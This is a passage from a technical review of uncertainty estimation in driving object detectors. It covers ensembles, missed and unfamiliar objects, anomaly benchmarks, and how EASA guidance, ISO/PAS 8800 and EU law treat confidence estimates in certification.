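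Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) later supported Abe and colleagues in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They studied random feature models, which resemble neural networks in which only the last layer learns. These models had more features than training examples, as is typical of modern networks. They proved that averaging infinitely many such models gives exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model, and that a finite ensemble comes close to a single model with the same total number of parameters.

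They also showed mathematically that the disagreement between members in these models measures the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and that of the infinitely wide model. If five networks place a pedestrian at distances between 18 and 22 metres, the spread would then indicate how much the answer might change with a larger network. It would not indicate the effect of more training data, although engineers usually interpret it that way.

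It is uncertain how far this applies to a road detector. Random feature models do not learn their own features, the proofs concern numerical predictions with little or no penalty on large weights, and the experiments used small datasets such as Californian house prices. Two of the three authors had also worked on the 2022 paper, so the support is not fully independent. Researchers have not settled on their view either, and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) still describes ensembles as widely regarded as the best method in practice.

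None of these studies compares an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and a single larger network on a road detection task using the same amount of computation. A developer who presents an ensemble's uncertainty as safety evidence would have to run that comparison on the car's actual chip and within its time limit, and include a recalibrated single detector with a variance head.

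## What about objects the model misses or has never seen?

Detectors attach their uncertainty estimates to boxes. If a detector draws no box around a pedestrian, it gives no confidence score, position variance or ensemble disagreement for that person. A detector can therefore have a low D-ECE while missing many people, and a failure rate based on boxes doesn't count those people.

*Failing to Learn* (2017) reported that the best detectors of the time missed far more objects than they falsely detected. Test drivers easily notice a false detection, because the car stops or swerves for no reason, but they may not notice a missed object unless the car comes close to hitting it.

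Tests of uncertainty can hide the gap too. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) examined the usual benchmark for detectors that meet unfamiliar objects. A Faster R-CNN detector trained on driving images produced no box above the confidence threshold for 59% of the pictures in one test set, so published results for that set described only about 40% of its images. In one photograph, the result includes a wrong "car" box but not the camels the detector missed.

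*What's in the Black Box?* (2022) identifies five mechanisms inside common detectors that cause them to miss objects. The chance of recovering a missed object depends mostly on whether the detector discarded a candidate box for it or never had a usable one.

### Ways to recover missed objects

The easiest remedy is to keep boxes that score below the threshold. The night-time pedestrian with a confidence of 0.42 would then reach the planner, which could weigh her score against the harm of hitting her. But the planner would also receive many more weak boxes. Even with calibrated scores, a planner that braked for every box with a confidence of 0.05 would brake for 19 false detections for every real object, on average. A tracker can remove some of these by requiring a box to persist over several frames. Lowering the threshold does not help if every candidate near the object has a score close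 to zero.

A second network can instead detect signs of a miss in the detector's internal features. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, trained one to raise an alarm when a detector had wrongly discarded a traffic sign. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, used a similar method for vehicles and people. They ran a trained detector on labelled images outside its training set and marked a frame as an error if any vehicle or person lacked a matching box. They then trained a small network to predict these errors from features at four depths of the detector.

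On two driving datasets, KITTI and BDD100K, Keser and Knoll compared it with a network that used only the detector's confidence scores. Here the AUROC measures how well each network separates frames with a miss from frames without one.

| Data and detector | AUROC, features | AUROC, confidence only | Error frames overlooked, features | Error frames overlooked, confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
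| KITTI, DETR | 0.91 | 0.85 | 21.0% | 18.1% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 0.74 | 19.9% | 31.3% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 13.2% | 41.9% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.72 | 0.70 | 3.1% | 16.5% |

Internal features contain evidence of misses that the confidence scores lack, although the gain in AUROC on BDD100K is tiny. The low 3.1% in the last row does not by itself show that the monitor is useful, because a monitor that raised an alarm on every frame would overlook nothing. Keser and Knoll's F1 score for this case, which combines precision and recall, implies that about 31% of the alarms were false. Each alarm also applies to the whole frame, so the planner can slow down but has no location to steer around. The network was trained only on missed vehicles and people, so its training gives no reason to expect alarms for lost cargo.

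Segmentation gives every pixel a class and a score, so an object has scores even if no box is drawn around it. Those scores can still be misleading if the model confidently labels the pixels of a fallen crate as "road". Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, report results for Fishyscapes LostAndFound, a set of real photographs with unexpected objects on the road. With the plain softmax score, a threshold that catches 95% of the objects' pixels also flags 46% of the normal pixels.

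Their own method looks for gaps in the area marked as road. They use a segmentation network in which one output consistently marks the road surface. They draw an outline around that surface and fill it in. Any part inside the outline that the network did not mark as road might be an object. They pass each such patch to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, which compares it with descriptions of the 19 known classes. If no class reaches a confidence of 0.8, the patch counts as an anomaly. This reduced the share of normal pixels flagged from 46% to 11%.

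The last step is better suited to finding unfamiliar objects than missed ones. If CLIP recognises a hole in the road as a person, the method treats the patch as ordinary. A monitor for missed pedestrians would instead need to raise an alarm when CLIP recognises a person where the detector has no box.

An occupancy grid, like the one Heidrich and colleagues tested, can register an obstacle without a box or a correct label, which would have been enough in the Tempe crash. Small objects are harder to register, because something like a plank on the road fills only a small part of one of the grid's half-metre cubes. Their tests covered calibration and damaged images, so they don't show how many missed objects the uncertainty would reveal.

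### Why unfamiliar objects can get confident labels

The training data may also have no label for some objects, such as animals and lost cargo. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road when the network was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs with no class for dogs. Any class the network chooses will be wrong, so the only useful response is high uncertainty. Cima and colleagues say that performance on unseen data cannot be guaranteed without first checking that inputs fit the expected distribution.

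Models often don't assign high uncertainty to objects they have never seen. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) shows a photograph in which Faster R-CNN labels sheep as cows and horses with 90% to 98% confidence. Softmax contributes to this overconfidence, as it did for the deer on the road, but earlier parts of the network can contribute too.

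Training rewards features that separate the known classes from each other. To tell cows from cars and people, a network can rely on four legs and a long body, and it loses nothing by ignoring wool. A sheep and a cow may then produce almost the same internal features, although the images differ. Researchers call this feature collapse. If h(x) stands for the features of image x, and the later layers calculate g(h(x)), then

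h(sheep) = h(cow) implies g(h(sheep)) = g(h(cow))

Everything calculated from those features is then the same for both animals, including the softmax score and the uncertainty from a last-layer Laplace approximation. A density model has the same weakness, because the sheep's features lie where the training data contained many cows. In practice the collapse is rarely complete, and methods for detecting unfamiliar objects depend on the remaining differences.

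*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that training on class labels discards useful differences. They searched for road anomalies with the same method but different features. Features from a network trained to classify labelled photographs gave an average precision of 52%. The same type of network gave 69% when its features came from DINOv3, a vision model that learned from images without class labels. The two networks also differ in the scale of their training, so this collapse may not explain the whole gap.

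A detector can also treat unfamiliar objects as background. Miller and colleagues distinguish objects that are absent from the training images from objects that are present but unlabelled. A detector learns to ignore the second kind. If thousands of training images show unlabelled rubbish bins at the roadside, the detector may draw no box around a bin that has rolled into the road, even if the bin is clearly visible.

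Ensembles share these problems because their members learn from the same images and labels, and giving each member different random starting weights does not add what the data lacks. Suppose each of five networks has a 10% chance of confidently labelling an unfamiliar animal as a cow. If their errors were independent, all five would do so once in 100,000 cases. If the error comes from a gap in the shared data, an animal that misleads one network may mislead the other four, and the rate could be close to 10%. The ensemble then looks certain because its members agree, as in the earlier example of three networks that all gave a score of 0.99.

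Deliberate manipulation of a model's inputs can also lower the uncertainty it reports.

### Open-set detection tests

An open-set test includes objects from classes that were not in the detector's training data. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) first applied Monte Carlo dropout to this problem and found that label uncertainty helped reject wrong detections. Later results with a different detector were worse. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) found that dropout did help if it was active only during testing. The paper compares dropout with OpenDet, a detector designed to recognise unknown objects.

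| Method | Passes | Unknown objects labelled as known | Average precision for unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 15,118 | 0% |
| With dropout | 1 | 18,227 | 5.7% |
| With dropout | 5 | 13,862 | 5.3% |
| With dropout | 50 | 12,757 | 4.9% |
| OpenDet | 1 | 11,286 | 14.9% |

Plain Faster R-CNN scores zero in the last column because it has no "unknown" label. The dropout version applies that label when the entropy is high. Increasing its passes from one to 50 reduced confusions with known classes but made it no better at finding unknown objects. OpenDet did better on both measures with a single pass.

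Miller and colleagues also obtained better results than dropout and ensembles with a single pass. Their method, GMM-Det, adds a term to the training loss that pulls the raw class scores of each known class towards a fixed point. After training, they fit a density model to the scores of each class. A new detection counts as unknown if its density is low under every model. Unlike repeated passes, this check adds very little time. They had no unknown objects to tune the density models with, so they used misclassified known objects instead.

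How a detector is likely to fail on an unfamiliar object depends on how closely the object resembles the training classes. Montoya and colleagues sorted their test images by this similarity. A detector that knows dogs and horses tends to put a box around a fox or a zebra but often gives it a known label. Objects that resemble no known class are less likely to get a wrong label and more likely to get no box. Better uncertainty estimates could help when an object is mislabeled, but not when it has no box.

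Montoya and colleagues also found that the older test sets contained people and other known classes, although the benchmark counted every detection in them as an error. A detector could therefore be penalized for correctly finding a person, so comparisons based on those sets need caution.

### Road-anomaly benchmarks

Road-anomaly benchmarks score individual pixels or lidar points, so a method cannot avoid a penalty by reporting no box. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) is one of the standard tests for cameras. Its anomaly track has 100 test images with unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene, and its obstacle track has 327 with small objects on the road. Average precision (AP) is 100% if every anomalous pixel has a higher anomaly score than every normal one.

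The first three rows below date from the benchmark's launch, and the others are figures that Delić and colleagues report.

| Method | Anomaly track (AP) | Obstacle track (AP) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax score | 28.0% | 15.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.9% | 3.7% |
| Ensemble | 17.7% | 1.1% |
| RbA | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| UNO | 96.3% | 93.2% |
| SAFe | 95.9% | 95.5% |

Dropout was no real improvement on the plain softmax score, and the ensemble was worse on both tracks. The newer methods use stronger networks, so not all of the gap comes from the choice of score. RbA treats a region as anomalous if it fits none of the known classes.

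SAFe uses two large pretrained vision models, DINOv3 and SAM3. It estimates how probable each patch's DINOv3 features are under the known road classes, and gives less probable patches a higher anomaly score. SAM3 divides the image into segments, and SAFe averages the scores within each one. SAFe then sets the score to the minimum wherever SAM3 recognises road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky. On LostAndFound, these SAM3 steps raised the average precision from 60% to 81%. But they also raised the share of normal pixels flagged at 95% recall from 2.5% to 11%, perhaps because SAM3 labelled some small objects as part of the road, so SAFe gave them the minimum score.

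Pretrained features are not enough by themselves. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) uses them without further training and reports an AP of 50% on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 photographs, compared with 95% for the best method it lists. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, He, Tang and colleagues (2026) add text descriptions of the known classes, mainly to suppress false alarms in the background.

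SAFe did much worse on harder tests than on those where it scored above 95%. On the anomaly images from the video part of ISSU, a larger benchmark, SAFe's AP was 29% after training on Cityscapes and 54% after training on ISSU's own data. Counting objects instead of pixels also lowers the result, since a few large objects can dominate the pixel count. On a benchmark that requires a separate outline for each object, SAFe reached 42% for road obstacles. It is also far too slow for a moving car. Processing one image takes 7.7 seconds on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 45 mph travels about 155 metres in that time.

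For lidar, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, published a benchmark of real drives past unexpected objects, some of them placed on purpose, such as chairs and buckets. Fewer than one lidar point in 2,000 belongs to an anomaly, so random scores would give an AP of about 0.05%. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports these results on the hidden test set, all with the same underlying network:

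| Method | AP | Normal points flagged at 95% recall | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.1% | 82% | 2% |
| Largest raw class score | 1.0% | 81% | 26% |
| Deep ensemble | 5.2% | 58% | 17% |
| Neural Distribution Prior | 61.3% | 3% | 26% |

Here the ensemble has a higher AP than the raw score, whereas on camera images it had a lower AP than softmax. Dropout is barely better than chance. The ranking of ensembles among the simple methods therefore varies, but in both tests they are far behind methods designed for anomalies. The new method had the advantage of training on artificial anomalies, which its developers made by distorting shapes in normal lidar data.

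*ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) combines lidar with eight cameras and processes about 22 scans a second. It reached an AP of 36% on STU's validation set, compared with 28% for an earlier lidar-only method. The paper's comparison omits Neural Distribution Prior, which had scored 74% on the same set some months before. At the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous points, ReinSeg also flags 20.55 million normal points in 1,960 scans. That is about 10,500 false alarms per scan, against an average of 45 anomalous points, so a planner could not simply brake for every flagged point.

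Neural Distribution Prior produces far fewer false points, but the share of objects it found fell from about half on the validation set to a quarter on the hidden test set. An object counts as found only if the flagged points match its shape well enough, so the method may have partly flagged some of the objects counted as missed. Even so, an assessor who saw only the AP of 61% could easily overestimate how many unexpected objects the method would find on the road.

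## What do certification rules ask for?

The applicable rules and their legal force determine whether a detector's calibration error, average precision or log of ensemble disagreement counts towards approval. EASA asks most explicitly for uncertainty estimates, but only in non-binding guidance. EU law on automated cars focuses on how the whole vehicle behaves.

Laws bind every manufacturer within their scope. The main EU law for automated cars is Regulation 2022/1426, and the AI Act covers artificial intelligence in general. Proposed rules, such as EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, are not yet binding. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract refers to them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers AI in cars. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera blinded by low sun,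 and UL 4600 covers safety cases for autonomous products. The aviation industry is still writing a standard for machine learning, ARP6983.

| Text | Field | Force | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | AI in general | EU law | in force since August 2024, duties start in stages |
| Regulation 2022/1426 | automated vehicles | EU law | in force |
| UN rules on automated driving | automated vehicles | international rules | agreed by July 2026 |
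| NPA 2025-07 | aviation | proposal | consultation closed in March 2026, EASA's responses pending in September |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | aviation | guidance | published in March 2024, Issue 03 in draft |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | aviation | voluntary standard | still forthcoming in August 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | road vehicles | voluntary specification | published in December 2024, due for revision |
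| ISO 21448 and UL 4600 | road vehicles, autonomous products | voluntary standards | published |

### EASA's objectives on confidence

EASA's Concept Paper covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. It lists numbered objectives, each stating what an applicant, the company seeking approval, "should" do. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. The objectives can still become binding for a single product through a special condition, an extra requirement for one design with a feature that the existing rules do not cover. EASA reported in its AI Roadmap 2.0 (2023) that it was already applying its first AI concept papers to certification projects in this way.

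The objectives on confidence and monitoring are in the chapter on explainability for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. The table illustrates them with examples for a camera system that finds the runway during a landing. These examples do not come from EASA.

| Objective | What the developer should provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | an indication of confidence in the output, from measurements or quantified uncertainty | a standard deviation for each corner of the runway |
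| EXP-05 | a check that inputs stay within the operational design domain, in range and in distribution | an alarm for images unlike those in training |
| EXP-06 | a check that outputs stay within specified performance boundaries | an alarm when the runway jumps 50 metres between frames |
| EXP-07 | a check that confidence stays within a specified level | an alarm when a standard deviation exceeds its limit |
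| EXP-08 | a recording of the results of these three checks | the time and type of every alarm |

EXP-04 leaves the developer a lot of freedom. "Quantification of the level of uncertainty" could mean a variance head, Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble. "Actual measurements" is harder to interpret. A developer might measure how often the detector was right in rain at a distance of 2 kilometres, then report that rate whenever the aircraft meets the same conditions. The rate would be correct on average but identical for every image taken in those conditions, so it could not warn the pilot about a single bad image.

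The objective also sets no minimum quality for the estimate and does not mention calibration. A developer could argue that a raw softmax score meets the objective, even though such scores are often overconfident. EASA calls calibration important in a passage about surrogate models, which are fast networks that stand in for slow physics simulations, but it circularly defines a calibrated model there as one that "produces calibrated probabilities". *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods achieve EASA's objectives. Developers therefore have to agree with EASA on what counts as an adequate estimate for each project.

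EXP-05 requires more than a list of limits. Suppose the operational design domain includes night landings, rain and steep approaches, but the training data contain hardly any steep approaches on rainy nights. Each value would be within range, so a range check would not flag the combination. To detect it, the developer would need something like the density models that Heidrich and colleagues used for occupancy prediction.

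EXP-06 is hard to meet in flight because nobody labels the images as they arrive, so the system cannot measure its own error. It has to use indirect checks, such as comparing the detected runway with a map and a satellite position, or with the previous frame.

EXP-07 can only catch errors where the model's confidence is low. It can't catch missed objects, such as a vehicle on the runway that the model drew no box around, because they have no confidence to compare with the limit. EASA's three checks are stronger together, since the input check may flag an unfamiliar image even when the confidence looks normal. None of them guarantees that the system will notice when it has missed a small object in an otherwise ordinary scene.

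The recording objectives may be the most useful to an investigator. EXP-08 on its own might require only the alarms, not the scores behind them. EXP-09 covers whatever operational data people need to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. As a way to meet EXP-09, EASA expects a record that lets an investigator reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs before an accident. For an airborne system, it expects the record to be stored in memory that survives a crash. The same data should let the developer check whether inputs in service are slowly drifting from those assumed during design. For the Tempe crash, such a record would have shown whether the software's confidence had fallen below its limit while the label was alternating.

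### Confidence and explanation are separate requests

The objectives just before EXP-04 suggest that EASA does not accept an uncertainty estimate as an explanation, although the chapter's title could give the impression that it does. EXP-01 requires the applicant to list everyone other than end users who needs an explanation, with their roles and expertise. EXP-02 requires a description of what each of them needs. EASA expects the explanations to strengthen the link between input and output, reveal any bias left in the trained model and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviours. EXP-03 requires the applicant to name the methods that will meet these needs.

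EASA refers to the report by Cima and colleagues for the methods. For whole networks, the report lists visualisations of filters, generative methods and inputs that maximally activate part of the network. For single outputs, it lists saliency maps, pictures of the network's activations and simple local approximations. Neither list includes uncertainty estimates, so a developer that delivers only an ensemble's disagreement would meet EXP-04 but still need a method for EXP-03.

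EASA connects the two requests. It assumes that the system's decisions may not always be fully reliable, so it suggests meeting EXP-07 by computing a level of confidence and including it in the explanations "as needed". Confidence is thus one part of an explanation, which fits Bhatt and colleagues' view that uncertainty complements explainability.

EASA's more recent description of explainability is broader than the preliminary definition that Cima and colleagues quoted, which was about how an application comes to its results. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes transparency and explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. An uncertainty estimate fits this description much better because it indicates a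 limitation of one output, although it still gives no reason for that output.

EASA also ties explainability to learning assurance, its term for evidence that the developer has controlled the data and training well enough for the model to perform as intended. The Concept Paper calls explainability "impractical" without the confidence that this evidence provides. This reasoning is sound, because if a developer's test images overlap with its training images, the measured error is too low and any uncertainty limit the developer sets with those images is too lenient. A saliency map then explains the output of a model whose real performance nobody knows, and a good uncertainty estimate cannot fix that.

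In conventional engineering, developers draw the process as a V, working down one side from requirements to code and up the other through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA adds a second dip for data, training and verification of the model, making the V a W. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) summarises what EASA expects from this process: measurable bounds on how well performance carries over to new data, tests against a formal specification, and evidence of stable behaviour throughout the operational design domain, including rare corner cases. EASA concedes that the process may not make the inside of a complex network transparent enough, so it has separate objectives for explanation.

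Work by Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center also shows why uncertainty estimates matter more for cameras than for some other uses of neural networks. They studied networks that compress large tables of collision-avoidance advice for pilots. Because the right answer is known for every entry, they can run the network on the whole table and store the right answer for each entry it gets wrong in a small correction table, which the software consults first. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries and the correction table supplied the rest, so a confidence score would add very little.

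The guarantee holds only at the points in the table, and a real aircraft will usually be somewhere between them. A perception model can't have even this limited guarantee, because there is no table of correct answers for all its possible inputs. For small greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 possible values for each pixel, the number of possible images has about 740,000 digits. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues report that other researchers have fitted machine learning into conventional assurance methods up to design assurance level C, for example to classify runway signs. Levels A and B, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, need methods specific to AI.

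### The aviation rules still in preparation

EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 and describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the NPA sets general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Even after adoption, specifications of this type are formally soft law, but they bind a manufacturer once EASA makes them part of the requirements for its product.

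The Concept Paper was meant as a basis for these rules, and the proposal still includes explainability. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists it among the main elements of the framework, along with technical robustness, safety risk mitigation and human oversight. EASA told Halldale that it would classify systems by their level of authority and then adjust the assurance requirements to the safety impact. EASA still has to answer the comments and adopt a text, so it is not yet known whether the final rules will require an indication of confidence, as EXP-04 does.

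A second proposal has to connect this general framework to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control, aerodromes and other domains. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), EASA planned to issue it in 2026. On 10 September Ryan still described it as a future step. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, place the rulemaking in a phase that runs until 2027. A developer that started work on a landing camera in December 2026 would therefore have to design it before knowing the final requirements.

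EASA (2026) also published a draft of Concept Paper Issue 03 on 3 June and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. If there is no pilot to read an uncertainty estimate, it helps during the flight only if other software acts on it, and the developer has to specify that response in advance.

The industry standard that could supply the missing methods is also unfinished. A joint group of SAE International and the European body EUROCAE is writing it, under the SAE number ARP6983 or AS6983 and the EUROCAE number ED-324. EASA intended to use it to help complete its list of accepted methods. In August 2026, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues still described it as forthcoming.

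### Standards for road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in safety-related electrical and electronic systems of series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. According to ISO, it focuses on machine learning but does not cover specific methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. It describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains.

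The contents list of ISO's final draft shows about three pages for a part titled "Derivation of refined AI safety requirements to manage uncertainty". The title refers to requirements that a developer writes, which need not include an uncertainty estimate from the network. For example, a developer can manage uncertainty about dark figures at night by adding training data, adding a radar, lowering the speed limit or requiring the detector to report a variance.

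A worked example shows how little the number may matter in practice. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, applies parts of the specification to a camera that detects stop signs. The argument runs from the road to the network:

1. A safety analysis of the vehicle gives an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles.
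2. From the frame rate, the braking distance and the number of signs on the route, the engineers derive a requirement for the detector. It must find stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
3. Two more requirements limit false detections and demand that each sign's position is accurate to within 1.2 metres.
4. The engineers translate all three into one target for the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.
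5. The network has to reach this target throughout stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction.

The developer then has to show that the chosen number satisfies the original requirements. Hawkins warns that a combined measure is usable only if the engineers understand how its parts trade off against each other. The warning is justified for a 95% detection rate, which detectors can meet in different ways. A car at 30 mph covers 80 metres in about six seconds, or 180 frames at 30 frames a second. A detector that finds a sign in 95% of those frames misses it in nine, which is harmless if the misses are scattered and a tracker fills the gaps. But if the 95% is an average over all signs, a detector could also meet it by finding nineteen out of twenty signs in every frame and never finding the other one.

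The target does not test calibration either, because average precision depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their values. Halving every score would turn a 0.9 into a 0.45 but leave the average precision unchanged. A detector could therefore pass with confidence scores that are useless as probabilities.

The requirements that Hawkins quotes from ISO/PAS 8800 do address uncertainty at the design stage. If the AI system meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space, the developer must identify this limitation and report it to the team responsible for the larger system. In the example, the selected network kept the required precision up to an artificial haze level of 0.5. The vehicle's designers can use such a limit to restrict where or how fast the car drives. Hawkins also suggests that the software might reject images that are too dark or noisy and put the vehicle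 into a safe state. This resembles EXP-05, but it is an example, not a requirement.

ISO 21448 helps engineers find hazards that an inadequate detector could cause even when it is working, and its older companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in hardware and software. UL 4600 requires a developer to present a safety case but sets no pass mark for perception. A developer may use uncertainty estimates as evidence under any of these standards if it can justify them.

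### Approving the behaviour of the whole vehicle

A European manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a vehicle: an authority examines one type, and the manufacturer then builds every car to match. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, studies Regulation 2022/1426, the first European framework of this kind for automated driving systems. Authorities cannot fully inspect such a system or verify in a laboratory how it will behave on real roads. Eriksson identifies three ways in which the regulation deals with this:

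- It confines automated driving to an operational design domain.
- It tests how the overall system behaves in chosen scenarios, not how particular components work.
- It moves part of the testing onto public roads and continues to monitor vehicles after sale.

Under this approach, an authority need not understand why a detector chose "bicycle". In the Tempe crash, an explanation of that label would not have revealed the tracker's fault or the braking delay. A test with a person pushing a bicycle across the road mid-block could have revealed them, if someone had thought to include it.

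Scenario testing is weaker for rare failures. If a car completes 300 independent runs of a scenario without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 100 runs, at the usual 95% confidence level. Tests of this size can expose a gross design error but cannot show that the detector misses one pedestrian in a million. Regulators therefore also want data from cars in service. Uncertainty estimates have no role in the scenario tests, but they might have one in this data. If they were stored with the detections, engineers could use them to find the scenes that deserve a closer look.

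Eriksson builds on the work of the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who distinguished opacity caused by company secrecy, by a lack of technical skill, and by the mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning. Eriksson adds the opacity of behaviour that emerges when a vehicle interacts with an open environment. An uncertainty estimate could reduce only a small part of this opacity. It may indicate that a bounding box is doubtful, but not how a following driver will react when the car brakes in response.

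Eriksson concludes that the framework leaves the uncertainties unresolved at approval and keeps adjusting both the rules and the technology after the cars are on the market, which makes the public subjects of a continuing experiment. This criticism applies to conventional cars as well as those that use opaque networks, since conventional cars also turn out to have defects after sale. It is strongest where approval depends on monitoring that people outside the car never agreed to.

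The UN rules follow the same general approach. Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos* reported on 7 July 2026 that UN members had agreed on approval rules requiring autonomous cars to be at least as safe as a human driver. It called the demands on their driving skill modest. The benchmark applies to the car's driving as a whole, so a manufacturer could in principle meet it with or without uncertainty estimates. European countries and Japan approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement that gives countries six months to object to a new regulation, so the rules could take effect around the turn of the year at the earliest.

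### How far the AI Act reaches

The European Commission's *AI Act* page includes AI-based safety components of products among the high-risk uses. A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes sounds like a clear case, and three of the Act's articles would then seem relevant:

- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output. The instructions must state its accuracy and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain the output.
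- Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life.

None of these articles requires an uncertainty estimate for each output. The accuracy referred to in Articles 13 and 15 is a property of the system as a whole, like the precision in a test report. An estimate could help a manufacturer meet Article 13 or 14, but clear instructions and a good warning light could also help.

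These articles do not apply directly to cars or aircraft. Article 2 exempts products under the EU's vehicle and aviation laws from most of the Act. Articles 107 to 109 instead oblige the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 108 does this for aviation, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response. Regulation 2022/1426 is older than the AI Act, so the obligation affects only later rules for automated cars. The Commission can also adapt the requirements, since it only has to take them into account, so a manufacturer cannot tell from Article 13 alone what its detector will have to report.

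The Act's own dates therefore matter less for vehicles than they seem to. The original text set 2 August 2027 as the start of the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until August 2028 at the latest. Car and aircraft manufacturers have to track their own sectors' rules instead.

Mobile robots and other machines are moving to a similar arrangement. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules in May 2026, according to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026). The Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the separate machinery law. Until then, manufacturers can follow standards developed for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that the law does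 not guarantee.

In one example, a forklift truck's AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. The driver gets no warning that explains the failure, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. EASA's objectives on monitoring and recording address this kind of gap in aviation, but they are only guidance. An investigator of the forklift failure would also need the sensor data, because the model produces no confidence score for a person it misses.

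## Can uncertainty estimates support a safety case?

Standards such as UL 4600 let a developer cite uncertainty estimates in a safety case if the developer can justify them, and the justification needed depends on how the estimates are used. Engineers can use them during development to find a detector's weak spots. A runtime monitor, a component that watches the detector on the road, can use them to trigger a fallback such as braking. A developer can also cite them as evidence that dangerous failures are rarer than a stated rate. An estimate that works well for choosing training images may be far too weak to support a claim about failure rates.

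### What each use requires

During development, an uncertainty estimate only has to beat random selection at finding frames worth labelling. Suppose a detector makes an error in 1 of every 1,000 frames, and an engineer has a million unlabelled frames. Annotating 10,000 random frames would reveal about 10 errors. If the 10,000 frames with the highest ensemble disagreement contain 500 errors, the estimate saves a lot of annotation work, though it misses about 500 others. The safety case would then rest on tests of the retrained detector, so it would not depend on the estimate being right.

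*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila et al., 2022) calls an estimator passive if it only collects information and active if it changes what the system does. A passive estimator can be slow to react to sudden events as long as it is accurate on average. An active one has to be accurate in each critical scene, though slightly overestimating the uncertainty may be welcome as a safety margin. It also has to work when the car is leaving the conditions the detector was built for, so its operational design domain usually has to be larger than the detector's. Finally, it has to react quickly. If the estimate is smoothed over several frames, it may rise too late when the car enters a dark tunnel.

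For testing, Sicking and colleagues turn each requirement into a data specification, a measure and a threshold. In one example, a car may overtake a cyclist only with high certainty of keeping a metre away. The data specification would require images with at least one cyclist, mostly at short distances and on urban roads. A developer might choose calibration error as the measure and 2% as the threshold.

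The data specification matters because good average calibration can hide poor calibration around cyclists, as it can for Heidrich and colleagues' occupancy network. If every box has a confidence of 0.95 and 95% of all boxes are correct, but only 70% of those around nearby cyclists are, the calibration error is zero overall and 25 percentage points for nearby cyclists.

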